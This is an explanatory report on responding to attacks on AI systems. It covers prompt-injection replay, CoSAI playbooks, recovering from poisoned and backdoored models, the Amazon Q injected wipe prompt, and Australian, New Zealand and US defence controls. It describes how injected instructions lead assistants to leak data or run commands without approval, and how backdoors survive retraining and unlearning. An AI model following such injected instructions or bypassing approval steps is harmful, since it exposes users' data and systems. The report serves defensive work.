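If an investigator replays a malicious email and the assistant ignores it, the attack may still have happened. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. If an injection works 5% of the time, 20 replays will all fail about 36% of the time. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

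CoSAI therefore advises keeping the model's raw output from the incident, together with the system prompt, the user's prompt and any other parameters. Investigators should also keep the retrieved text and tool results, because they were part of the model's input. Replays are still useful for testing a fix, but the investigator should run them in an isolated copy with simulated tools. Otherwise a successful replay could send the stolen contract out again.

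AI tools can help investigators summarise thousands of log entries, but CoSAI warns that attackers can also target these tools. The log of an injection attack contains the injected instruction, and a model that reads the log might follow it. A model with no tools or network access could at worst produce a misleading summary.

### What the playbooks cover

A playbook sets out the steps for handling one kind of incident, so staff don't have to work them out under pressure. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced CoSAI's framework in November. The framework follows NIST's guidance on incident response, which uses the same six functions as the CSF. It also assigns responsibility for decisions. In its example, an AI engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team advises.

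Its six sample playbooks are less complete than the main text. In the one for prompt injection, software scans user input, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack patterns. If the malicious instruction came from the user, the software suspends the session. If it came from a retrieved document, the software removes the document or filters it more strictly, and if it was in an agent's settings, the software disables the agent. The SOC receives an alert only after these steps. The branch for retrieved documents has no step for revoking credentials or checking what the assistant has already sent, so the analyst has to remember both.

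The poisoning playbook scans a dataset for odd labels or shifts in its contents and ends with a person reviewing the results. Containment and recovery appear only in the main text. None of the six playbooks covers an altered file that evades a classifier, although CoSAI names evasion as a type of incident that needs a playbook.

CoSAI wrote the sample playbooks in CACAO, a format that lets security software carry out a playbook's steps automatically. But the prompt-injection playbook uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" type, neither of which appears in CoSAI's summary of the format, so a team will probably have to rewrite the playbook before software can run it.

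The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA and its partners, and includes checklists of what to report. It is of little help in deciding which tool to disable, so a firm hit by the malicious email would use CoSAI's framework to limit its own damage and CISA's playbook to help warn others who might receive the same message.

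### Why a backup may bring the attack back

After ransomware, a firm restores files from before the encryption, which usually has an obvious date. Poisoning often has no obvious date. Suppose an attacker corrupts a dataset on 1 March, the firm trains a fraud model on it on 10 March, and someone notices the backdoor on 1 June. Every backup of the model since 10 March contains the backdoor, and each will pass an ordinary integrity check. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, makes the general point that poisoned data may already have affected the model by the time anyone identifies the attack.

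The firm therefore needs to know when the bad data arrived and which models were trained on it. If its records show that the February model was trained on an older, clean dataset, rolling back to that model removes the backdoor. Rolling back is quick, but the firm loses whatever later models learned about new kinds of fraud. It must also clean the current dataset, or the next training run will restore the backdoor.

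Rollback helps much less with the other attacks, because an older model often has the same weakness. Recovery from evasion includes rechecking the files that the scanner has passed since the attack began. After an injection, the firm has to clean the assistant's memory and document store and reverse the assistant's actions where possible, though it can't recall a contract that has already reached a stranger.

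### Retraining

If no clean model exists, the firm can retrain from scratch on data without the poisoned examples. In the *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* tests, retraining restored 100% of the summarisation models' normal behaviour. That result depended on removing the poisoned examples, which the researchers could do easily because they had planted them.

Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if some of the poison remains unidentified, because the new model learns the same backdoor from it. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the firm found 200, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Removing the 200 might therefore make no difference.

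Security teams can use fewer resources by keeping the poisoned model and training it further on clean data. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested this on a model with about 3 billion parameters, making ten passes through the original training data with the poison removed. The backdoor's success rate fell from 90.29% to 22.56%. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly would still have a good chance of success.

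### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's parameters so it gets worse at reproducing the poisoned examples. Another method trains the model on ordinary text that contains the backdoor's trigger but continues normally, so the model learns to ignore the trigger.

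Unlearning seems to work well when the defender knows the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes how to train poisoned models to state their own triggers. Unlearning with those triggers reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 5.10% in five models. When the researchers instead used triggers found by an automated search, the rate stayed between 36.36% and 100%. Unlearning can also damage the model. In one case, a different removal method cut a model's score from 69.60% to 10.80% on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

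Removing one backdoor sometimes weakens others, which a defender can use when the trigger is unknown. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight kinds of backdoor across six language models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. For comparison, the researchers also trained briefly on clean text, which left the backdoors in place.

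Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, to try to remove an attacker's unknown backdoor too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this in 115 experiments. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, removing one that the defender knew also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). That would be a large improvement for a firm with no clean model, but the firm couldn't tell whether the attacker's backdoor in its model was among the 13% that remained.

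Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current unlearning methods aren't "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) finds that results vary greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender has identified the poisoned data. For example, one method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled examples, but not when unlearning 5,000.

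Deleting data can also trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who plants poisoned examples in the training data, along with others that hide their effect. The attacker then asks the firm to delete the second set, perhaps as a privacy request, and the poison takes effect. A firm should therefore repeat its security tests after deleting data, including when the deletion is part of a recovery.

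On this evidence, rolling back to a model that certainly predates the poison is the safest choice. Retraining is the next best choice if the firm can find nearly all the bad data. Unlearning is worth trying when retraining would cost too much and the firm knows the trigger. Otherwise, it is better treated as a temporary measure. Whichever method the firm uses, it should test the model against the original attack many times before returning it to service. CoSAI recommends restoring the service gradually, with closer monitoring than usual.

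### The malicious prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into the extension that told the assistant to wipe the user's system. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the cause and the fix in two bulletins. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) gives the dates when the attacker inserted the prompt and when the affected version came out, which the bulletins omit.

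| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The attacker adds the prompt to the extension's public code |
| 17 July | AWS releases version 1.84.0, which contains it |
| 23 July | AWS publishes a bulletin and says it has released a fixed version, 1.85 |
| 25 July | AWS revises the bulletin and publishes another on the cause |

The attacker got in through CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically turns source code into finished software. An outsider could submit a proposed code change that, when CodeBuild processed it, copied an access token from the build system's memory (AWS, 2025). The attacker used this method to steal a token for the extension's repository. The token had more permissions than it needed, so the attacker could add code directly, and the release process automatically included that code. A filter on users' prompts would have helped little, because the malicious prompt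 arrived inside AWS's own software.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 to prevent new installations. Existing copies remained on users' machines, so AWS told customers to delete them, including any modified versions, and published the file's hash. A SOC could search the firm's computers for that hash.

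The first version of AWS's bulletin, dated 23 July, was more reassuring than the facts justified. It described an "attempted" code modification that had not affected end users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to customers, but said that a syntax error had stopped the code from executing. A firm that read only the first version might not have searched for the extension. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, says that the code did run on users' machines and then failed because of a typo. In both accounts the mistake prevented any damage, but if Wiz is right, the failed attempt might have left traces in the logs of affected machines.

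To prevent a repeat, AWS added protection against copying the build system's memory. It also advised customers not to build code from untrusted contributors automatically, to replace any exposed credentials that allow code changes, and to check their repository logs for unusual activity. These measures address the stolen token but don't stop the assistant from following malicious text. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reported that instructions hidden in a file could make the assistant run some commands without the user's approval. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that faulty build filters on four other repositories could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions.

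## How does Australia's Information Security Manual treat AI systems?

NIST's profile and overlays are still drafts, but Australia's *Information security manual* (ISM) has contained controls for AI applications since June 2024. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that publishes the manual, revises it about every three months and lists the changes each time. Those lists show that ASD has repeatedly changed its view of where attacks on AI belong.

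### Principles and controls

The manual has two layers. In the first, the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) *Cyber security principles* (2026) sets out 49 short principles under the same six functions as NIST's framework, and only one of them mentions AI. The second is a set of guidelines on topics such as software development, system hardening and system access, which contain the numbered controls. Each control is a recommendation with a revision number and the date of its last change. ASD arranges the controls by topic, so a reader who wants to know which of them help with detection has to sort them by hand.

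The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) describes the manual as advice, which organisations don't have to follow unless legislation or a lawful direction compels them. However, iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a 2026 advisory under the government's protective security policy told government agencies to implement the manual's recommendations. The advisory also pointed them to the Essential Eight, ASD's much shorter list of priorities. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* notes that the new AI controls don't count towards the Essential Eight, so an agency could do well on that list without implementing any of the AI controls.

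### Applicability markings

Each control's markings show which systems it applies to: NC for non-classified systems inside or outside government, OS for OFFICIAL: Sensitive, P for PROTECTED, S for SECRET and TS for TOP SECRET. Most of the AI controls carry all five markings. ISM-2112, which recommends that AI applications processing classified data have no direct access to external public data sources, has no NC marking. A government department whose AI assistant handles PROTECTED data should therefore turn off web search or be ready to explain to its authorising officer why it hasn't, but a bank using the same assistant can leave web search on.

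The markings only give the system owner an initial set of controls to tailor. An assessor then agrees the scope of the assessment with the owner and the authorising officer. For systems up to SECRET, the assessor can work for the organisation or come from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). ASD assessors, or their delegates, can assess TOP SECRET systems.

In Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026), the IRAP assessor Gaurav Vikash explains that if a system contains no AI, assessors mark the AI controls as not applicable and record a justification. He finds that teams get into trouble over features nobody thought of as AI, such as a document summariser added after everyone had agreed on the system's boundary.

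Vikash also explains that an assessment uses the edition of the manual in force on the day, and that a cloud service used by government must have been assessed within the previous 24 months. A service assessed in August 2026 could rely on that report until August 2028, even though the most important control on indirect prompt injection was added in September 2026. He thinks adding an AI feature to an assessed system should trigger a new assessment sooner. If the system already had the AI feature, the organisation has to notice the new control itself.

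ASD also warns that its controls are a baseline and that each organisation must still analyse its own risks, so system owners remain responsible for dealing with attacks that the manual doesn't mention.

### The first two AI controls

The Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2024 Changes* (2024) added two controls for applications built on large language models. ISM-1923 recommended that developers mitigate the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. ISM-1924 recommended that applications evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts to detect adversarial suffixes. These are strings that an attacker adds to a forbidden request to make the model comply. Attackers can find them by automated search, and the strings often look like nonsense.

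To calculate perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, a language model gives each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a language model gave every token in a prompt a one-in-20 chance, the prompt's perplexity would be 20. Suppose an attacker writes 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, then adds 20 nonsense tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316, so a filter that blocks anything above 100 would stop it. But if the attacker writes 380 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the perplexity falls to about 26 and the prompt gets through. Scoring each sentence separately, as the control's wording suggests, would still expose the suffix.

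A perplexity filter would miss most direct prompt injections because they are written in ordinary English, such as "repeat your earlier instructions". It might also block harmless prompts that contain program code or part numbers.

### From OWASP's list to separate controls

The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025) broadened ISM-1924 from large language models to all generative AI, and from harmful content to unintended behaviour. The revised control no longer mentions perplexity and instead recommends that applications evaluate users' prompts, by any method, to detect and mitigate adversarial inputs. This covers direct prompt injection much better, but compliance is harder to assess. An assessor could previously ask which perplexity threshold the developer had chosen, but might now have to judge whether a list of banned phrases is enough.

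The same release added ISM-2072, which covers storing models in file formats that can't run arbitrary code. This addresses conventional malware hidden in a model file, but not a backdoor in the model's parameters.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025), ASD withdrew ISM-1923 and added 11 controls to the guidelines for developing AI applications:

| Heading in the manual | Controls | What ASD recommends |
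|---|---|---|
| Secure AI application development | ISM-2084, ISM-2085 | Document models and their risks; don't expose exact confidence scores |
| AI model poisoning | ISM-2086 to ISM-2088 | Verify the source and integrity of models and training data; validate the data |
| Unbounded consumption | ISM-2089 to ISM-2091 | Monitor model performance; limit queries and resources |
| Excessive agency | ISM-2092, ISM-2093 | Give applications fine-grained permissions; restrict access to sensitive data by role |
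| Sensitive data disclosure and improper output | ISM-2094 | Filter what the application produces |

ASD gave no reason for withdrawing ISM-1923 and didn't describe the new controls as its replacement. But "unbounded consumption" and "excessive agency" are terms from OWASP's list, so ASD seems to have kept much of the list while dropping the reference to it. Another new control, ISM-2074, recommends a policy on how staff use general-purpose AI.

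### Boards, consent and human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *March 2026 changes* (2026) introduced GOV-08, the only principle that mentions AI. It makes the board or executive committee accountable for ensuring that AI is secure, controllable, human-supervised and used ethically. The Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2025 changes* (2025) already included a principle that made boards accountable for security in general. GOV-08 adds controllability, human supervision and ethical use, which an assessor will probably find harder to check than a login setting.

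Two controls added in March cover data and devices. ISM-2103 recommends that organisations obtain the data owner's informed consent before using organisational data to train or improve a model. ISM-2095 covers staff who use their own phones or computers to reach OFFICIAL: Sensitive or PROTECTED systems, and recommends forbidding them to give unapproved AI agents access. This helps against indirect injection, because an attacker who misleads a personal agent could otherwise reach work data without touching any AI system the organisation runs.

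ASD split the manual's old Govern group of principles into Govern and Identify in June 2024 and added Recover in September 2025. The March 2026 notes amend existing principles under all six functions. Cybernion wrongly dates the restructure into six functions to March 2026, perhaps because ASD also added 16 principles that month. It also describes June 2026 as the first time the manual treated AI applications as an attack surface, but ISM-1923 and ISM-1924 had done so two years earlier. An organisation that relied on Cybernion's account might assume that an assessment from 2025 had no AI controls to test.

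The June 2026 edition added three controls for AI applications on staff computers, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026). ISM-2112 restricts access to public data sources, ISM-2113 concerns human approval, and ISM-2114 recommends recording an application's normal behaviour and watching for deviations. This monitoring might reveal a hijacked assistant but could easily miss a backdoor that acts on a few chosen inputs.

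ISM-2113 originally required an application to flag "organisationally defined" risky actions for approval, so an organisation could comply by listing very few. The control changed within three months, and since September the application must require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. ASD's examples include changing privileges, disabling security controls, committing money and sending data outside the system. ASD also recommends showing the user the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the likely consequences. For example, an email assistant about to send a contract to a stranger would first show the user the stranger's address.

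In June, ASD also added other uses of AI to the manual. It now recommends using suitable AI models to help detect attacks and test software, and it applies its rules for software developers to AI that writes code. According to IDM, the manual doesn't specify what evidence would show that a model is suitable.

### Agents as users

The AI material in the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) is mostly about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the new text online on 3 September, and it was still the latest edition in October. The next edition would come in December 2026 on the usual schedule.

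ISM-2133 recommends giving each AI agent a unique identity, separate from those of staff and other agents. Otherwise, if an assistant forwards a contract while logged in as its user, the mail log shows only that the user sent it, and an analyst can't tell which of them acted. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes the same advice in guidance that ASD issued with its American counterpart.

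ISM-2134 and ISM-2135 recommend a register of agents. It lists each agent's owner and purpose, its identities and credentials, and the tools, permissions and data it can use. During an incident, a responder could use the register to find which credentials to revoke. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) treats the model and its version as optional entries. An investigator will often need both, so an organisation should record them anyway.

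Under the same guidelines, the general rules on identifying, authorising and monitoring users also cover non-human users, including agents. Some older controls therefore apply to agents. ISM-1852 limits users to the access they need, and ISM-1404 disables unprivileged access after 45 days of inactivity. ISM-1591 recommends suspending a user's access as soon as practicable when the user is found to be engaged in malicious activity. A SOC could rely on that control to cut off the access of an agent that is following an attacker's instructions, even though the agent has no malicious intent.

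But in the same release, ASD changed "users" to "human users" in 37 controls. For some, the change is obviously right, because an agent can't show proof of identity at a help desk. It is less obviously right for others, such as ISM-1491, which prevents unprivileged human users from running script engines such as PowerShell, and ISM-1592, which prevents them from installing unapproved applications. Read literally, neither now restricts an AI agent. ASD may have wanted to exempt automated services that need to run scripts. Other controls limit which programs can run on a machine, and a new one limits agents' tools, so there may be no real gap. Still, configuring an agent's account by copying the rules for unprivileged staff is safer than following the new wording exactly.

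### Where the four attacks now sit

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) contains most of the relevant controls. ASD doesn't label them with identifiers from NIST's taxonomy or MITRE ATLAS, so the placements below are based on the controls' headings and wording.

| Attack | Heading in the manual | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Prompt injection | ISM-1924 |
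| Indirect prompt injection | Excessive agency | ISM-2156 to ISM-2159 |
| Data poisoning | AI model poisoning | ISM-2086 to ISM-2088 |
| Evasion | None | None by name; ISM-2085 and ISM-2090 help |

#### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The ISM lists one control under "Prompt injection", ISM-1924, which covers only what users type (direct injection). Instructions hidden in an email or a web page (indirect injection) come under "Excessive agency". ASD's division makes technical sense, since screening prompts suits direct injection and limiting what the agent can do suits indirect injection. But this reasoning isn't clear from the headings, and a developer in a hurry could implement only ISM-1924 and assume it covers all prompt injection.

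The four controls on agents, all new in September 2026, work at different points. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. ISM-2156 limits the assistant to the tools it needs for its intended purpose, so an assistant meant only to summarise email shouldn't have a tool for sending it. ISM-2157 lets each tool do only what both the user's access and an authorisation for the particular task permit. The employee may be able to open payroll files, but summarising email doesn't require them, so the assistant can't open them during that task. ISM-2157 is stricter than matching the assistant's permissions to the user's, but less strict than David C's rule, under which the assistant's permissions drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

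ISM-2158 recommends that agents treat retrieved outside content as untrusted throughout processing, mark it as separate from system instructions, and validate and sanitise it. The content stays untrusted even after sanitisation because ASD accepts that these steps cannot "eliminate indirect prompt injection". This caveat is useful to an authorising officer, who might otherwise see a filter listed in the security plan and assume the risk was gone.

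ISM-2158 requires more than current models can deliver. Under the control, retrieved content must not be able to override access controls, tool permissions, approval requirements or system instructions. Ordinary software can enforce the first three whatever the model produces, but the model cannot guarantee that retrieved content won't override its system instructions. For SQL injection, the same guidelines recommend parameterised queries (ISM-1276), a specific technique that an assessor can look for in the code. ISM-2158 instead specifies an outcome, which developers can come close to with a design such as CaMeL. For most assistants built without such a design, an assessor would have to record the control as partly met, with a residual risk for someone to accept.

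ISM-2158 also applies only to agentic applications, which ASD says can invoke tools, browse external content, run code or call other systems on their own. A supplier could argue that an assistant isn't agentic if it only searches mail and answers questions, although Copilot was doing much the same when EchoLeak leaked data through an image link. If the assessor accepted that argument, only the general limits on access and ISM-2094, which covers output filtering, would remain. An organisation would do better to apply ISM-2158 to any application that puts outside text in a prompt.

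#### Data poisoning

The heading "Artificial intelligence model poisoning" is in the right place, but the explanation under it describes how models may expose sensitive data and proprietary algorithms through their output, which is a different problem. The manual repeats this passage almost word for word under "Sensitive data exposure and improper output", where it belongs, so the mismatch is probably a copying mistake.

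The mistake matters because ASD intends each explanation to help organisations identify the risk that the controls address. Someone using this text to fill in a risk register would record a data leak and might never consider who could tamper with the training set. An assessor judging whether an alternative safeguard meets the purpose of ISM-2087 would also be working from the wrong purpose.

The three controls are sensible. ISM-2086 covers the source and integrity of models, and ISM-2087 does the same for training data. ISM-2088 recommends validation to keep that data reliable and accurate. But integrity checks and ordinary validation can miss poisoned data, and none of the three recommends testing a finished model for backdoors or recording which dataset each model was trained on.

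They also don't cover a false document in a retrieval store. ISM-2158 would keep such a document from changing an agent's permissions, but the agent could still repeat wrong bank details from it.

#### Evasion

No control in the AI development guidelines mentions evasion by name, nor do the AI controls on hardening and system access, but two December controls help against it. ISM-2085 recommends hiding exact confidence scores, though the word "exact" seems to allow rounded ones. If a fraud model rounds both 0.91 and 0.88 to 0.9, a thief can't tell that a small change lowered the score.

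ISM-2090 recommends limiting queries, which ASD explains as a defence against disrupted services, high bills and copying of the model. A team guarding against those problems might allow each account several thousand queries a day. Evasion attacks such as RayS may need only a few hundred, so the team could implement the control fully and still do little to hinder them. The manual gives no number, and a team unaware of evasion has no reason to choose a lower limit.

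ASD does address the most familiar case, malware that gets past a scanner, as ordinary computer security. The hardening guidelines acknowledge that attackers can easily alter malicious code to escape signature-based detection. They recommend antivirus software with several detection methods (ISM-1417) and software that monitors the behaviour of running programs (ISM-1341). An altered file would have to defeat all of these, which is good protection for a malware scanner. Fraud models and CV-screening models usually have no such additional defences, and the manual gives their owners little indication that they need them.

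The guidelines recommend threat modelling for all software and link to NIST's taxonomy, which defines evasion, so a careful reader could still find the attack. The link leads to the 2023 version, although NIST published a newer one in 2025.

### Little on response and recovery

Sorting 27 of the manual's controls for securing AI by function gives a lopsided result:

| Function | Controls | Examples |
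|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1 | Policy on using general-purpose AI |
| Identify | 4 | Register of agents, validation of training data |
| Protect | 19 | Tool limits, human approval, query limits |
| Detect | 3 | Monitoring of behaviour, logging of tool use |
| Respond | 0 | |
| Recover | 0 | |

Another reader might classify a few of these differently, but hardly any could go under the last two functions, so organisations would have to rely on the general controls for incidents and backups. One of these, ISM-2151, new in September 2026, recommends backups that nobody can modify or delete for a set period. Such backups protect well against ransomware but would also preserve a poisoned model.

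For detection, ISM-2159 recommends logging every tool call, external request and output of an agentic application in "sufficient detail" for an investigation. It doesn't mention the user's prompt or the retrieved documents, but a careful team would read that phrase as including them.

ISM-2159 is also hard to reconcile with ISM-2123, introduced in June 2026, which recommends securely deleting all prompts and outputs when a chat session is removed from an application. An employee who had used a direct injection to extract other people's records could then delete the chat, and a system that followed ISM-2123 literally would destroy the evidence. IDM notes that copies may remain in logs, indexes and backups after a visible chat is removed, and presents this as a difficulty in implementing the control, but those copies may be the only evidence left for an investigator. ASD doesn't say which control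 takes precedence. An organisation could treat the security log as a separate record with its own retention period and tell users so.

### Pointing to a list or writing controls

ISM-1923 covered ten very different risks in a single recommendation. An assessor could hardly give one verdict on prompt injection, misinformation and supply-chain flaws together, and "mitigated" has no clear meaning for an attack that nobody knows how to prevent. The controls that followed are narrower. An assessor can check whether an application's output shows exact confidence scores, or ask to see the setting that limits queries.

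Separate controls also let ASD decide when its manual changes. If ISM-1923 had still been in force when OWASP published its 2026 edition, the control's meaning could have changed without any revision by ASD. Two assessors using different editions could then have reached different conclusions about the same system. Now anyone can check a control's revision number and date to see whether it has changed since the last assessment.

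ASD's approach gives up some breadth. Of the ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list, six have a matching heading in the AI development guidelines: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency and unbounded consumption. The controls on verifying models and data cover part of a seventh, supply chain. The AI section does not mention system prompt leakage, weaknesses in the search software behind retrieval, or misinformation. Omitting misinformation is arguably no loss, since it often involves no attacker. Omitting retrieval weaknesses matters more, because many organisations connect models to their own documents.

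The manual also had no control on untrusted retrieved content for nine months. ISM-1923 had covered indirect prompt injection because it referred to an OWASP list whose entry on prompt injection includes the indirect kind. ASD withdrew that control in December 2025 and did not address untrusted retrieved content again until it added ISM-2158 in September 2026. In the meantime, the access controls could still limit the damage from an indirect injection, and from June 2026 so could human approval. But an organisation could have implemented every AI control in the manual without considering that an email might contain instructions. OWASP had already published its separate list for agents in December 2025, the month ASD withdrew ISM-1923.

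For web applications, ASD still recommends mitigating the main OWASP Top 10 (ISM-1850) and OWASP's list on programming interfaces (ISM-1851). Those lists cover weaknesses that developers have understood for years and often know how to fix. The LLM list is newer and less settled, which may be why ASD treated it differently.

The guidelines still recommend both of OWASP's AI lists as further reading, but their link for LLM applications goes to the 2025 edition, which OWASP had replaced a month before the September release. An organisation can make up for most of the lost breadth by comparing each new OWASP edition with its own security plan, without waiting for ASD, and recording a reason for every entry that has no control.

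## How do other national security manuals treat AI systems?

Australia includes controls for AI in the manual its assessors already use. New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom have mostly relied on general controls or put AI in separate documents. For a security team, the most important differences are whether AI has its own controls, whether anyone must follow them, which of the four attacks they name and how often the text changes.

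### New Zealand

New Zealand's closest equivalent to the Australian manual comes from the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), an intelligence agency. The online overview, NCSC New Zealand's *New Zealand Information Security Manual*, lists nine topics, including authentication, logging and supply chains, but not AI. The release note for version 3.9, NCSC New Zealand's *NZISM v3.9 Release* (2025), covers passwords, incident reporting, printers and Wi-Fi. The manual could still mention AI in passing, but an agency that has just bought an AI email assistant has no AI topic to start from.

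Many of the general controls still apply to that assistant. For example, version 3.9 extended logging to include event monitoring, which could help an analyst trace what the assistant did. But nothing in the release note would lead a reader to ask how the assistant would handle an email that contains instructions.

GCSB's *New Zealand Information Security Manual* (2025) uses firmer wording than Australia's, marking controls as MUST or SHOULD. An agency that leaves out a relevant MUST control has to justify this to its accreditation authority and choose other safeguards to manage the risk. For most systems, that authority is the agency head or a senior executive acting for them. In Australia, the chief information security officer usually makes the decision.

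GCSB also distinguishes between waivers and exceptions, a distinction that suits prompt injection well. A waiver covers a requirement that the agency can't meet yet. It is valid only in the short term, and the system can't receive full accreditation until the agency has met the waiver's conditions. An exception covers a requirement that the agency can't meet at all, for instance because there is no viable alternative, and it lasts no longer than the accreditation.

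If New Zealand adopted a control like Australia's ISM-2158, which requires that retrieved text never override an assistant's system instructions, an agency could get a waiver while it built an approval step for outgoing mail. It would need an exception for the requirement about system instructions, which current models can't be guaranteed to meet. The agency head would then have to accept a named risk and review it when the accreditation expired. GCSB adds that merely acknowledging a risk isn't effective risk management, so the agency should still limit what a manipulated assistant can do.

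#### What agencies use instead

New Zealand's advice on AI is spread across many documents. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) describes overlapping material from the officials responsible for government data, digital services and information security. This material includes a public service AI framework, guidelines on responsible AI and the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment on the use of algorithms. A toolkit for assessing the impact of algorithms supports the charter, but nobody enforces it, and no agency has published a completed assessment.

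Bocacao and colleagues propose a New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, separate from the security manual, to bring the technical guidance together. Their main concerns are explaining decisions, protecting privacy and keeping records. A manual built around those concerns would help an agency justify using a model to assess benefit claims, but might not cover how to stop someone poisoning the training data.

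NCSC-NZ's joint supply-chain guidance (March 2026) is probably the more useful New Zealand publication on attacks against AI. It names data poisoning but is advisory. NCSC-NZ's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) is also for government agencies, but deals mainly with attackers who use AI.

Agencies under the government's information security mandate also have a shorter list of basic expectations. NCSC New Zealand's *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025) says they map to both the security manual and a cyber security framework, and that the centre assesses compliance through the government's wider protective security programme. So if GCSB added AI controls to the manual, it would already have a way to check whether agencies were meeting related expectations.

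GCSB updates its *New Zealand Information Security Manual* fairly regularly. *GCSB updates NZ Information Security Manual* (Bushell-Embling, 2024) describes a March 2024 update that removed one control on managing cryptographic keys, added another and modified a third. Version 3.8 (GCSB, 2024) is dated September 2024, and version 3.9 came out in May 2025. GCSB could have added AI controls in any of these updates, so infrequent publication doesn't explain why the manual has no separate topic for AI.

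### The Pentagon's tailoring guide

Instruction 1253 from the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253) governs how organisations categorise national security systems and select controls for them. The controls have the same identifiers as those in SP 800-53. Since October 2023, the Department of Defense has required its organisations to use these controls for all their systems.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this process to AI. It adds no new controls. For each stage of the AI lifecycle, it lists threats, drawn largely from MITRE ATLAS, and existing controls to consider:

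| Stage | Threats | Controls and enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | A compromised supply chain | 15 |
| Development | Four, including model poisoning and misconfiguration | About 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23, including evasion and "injection attacks" | About 120 |
| Monitoring | Three, including evasion | 5 |

System owners decide which of these controls are appropriate and feasible, but every system still needs authorisation before it operates. Owners must record departures from the usual controls in the security plan and track any unmitigated risks that result. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though the department expects organisations to use it in their annual control reviews.

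#### What the tables leave out

The department doesn't pair individual threats with individual controls, so it connects the two even more loosely than a crosswalk would. For deployment, it lists 23 threats in one table and about 120 controls in the next, and a team worried about evasion can't tell which controls would help. For example, multifactor login, one of the listed controls, keeps intruders out of accounts but doesn't stop a customer from submitting an altered payment to a fraud model.

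The department names data poisoning and evasion but not prompt injection. The nearest entry is "injection attacks", which a reader could easily take to mean SQL injection because the department lists it beside broken authentication and misconfiguration, two common weaknesses of web applications. The deployment list includes the controls that best fit indirect prompt injection, AC-4 (information flow) and AC-6 (least privilege), so a team that recognises the attack can find relevant controls there.

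Dividing the controls by lifecycle stage also separates some of them from the threats they address. The development list has a full set of logging controls, including AU-2 on which events to log and AU-3 on what each record contains, but the deployment and monitoring lists have none from that family. Investigating an indirect injection requires logs from the deployed assistant. SI-7, on software and information integrity, also appears only under development, although the department warns that poisoning can affect deployed systems too. Other policies still require monitoring, and a sensible team would carry these controls forward, but a team that tailored its controls strictly by stage might drop them.

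The guide covers response and recovery better than NIST's overlay outline or Australia's AI controls. Its deployment list includes incident handling, incident response plans, contingency plans, backups and the retention of earlier configurations. But the department only names these controls, so a team must still work out how to find a model that predates a poisoning attack.

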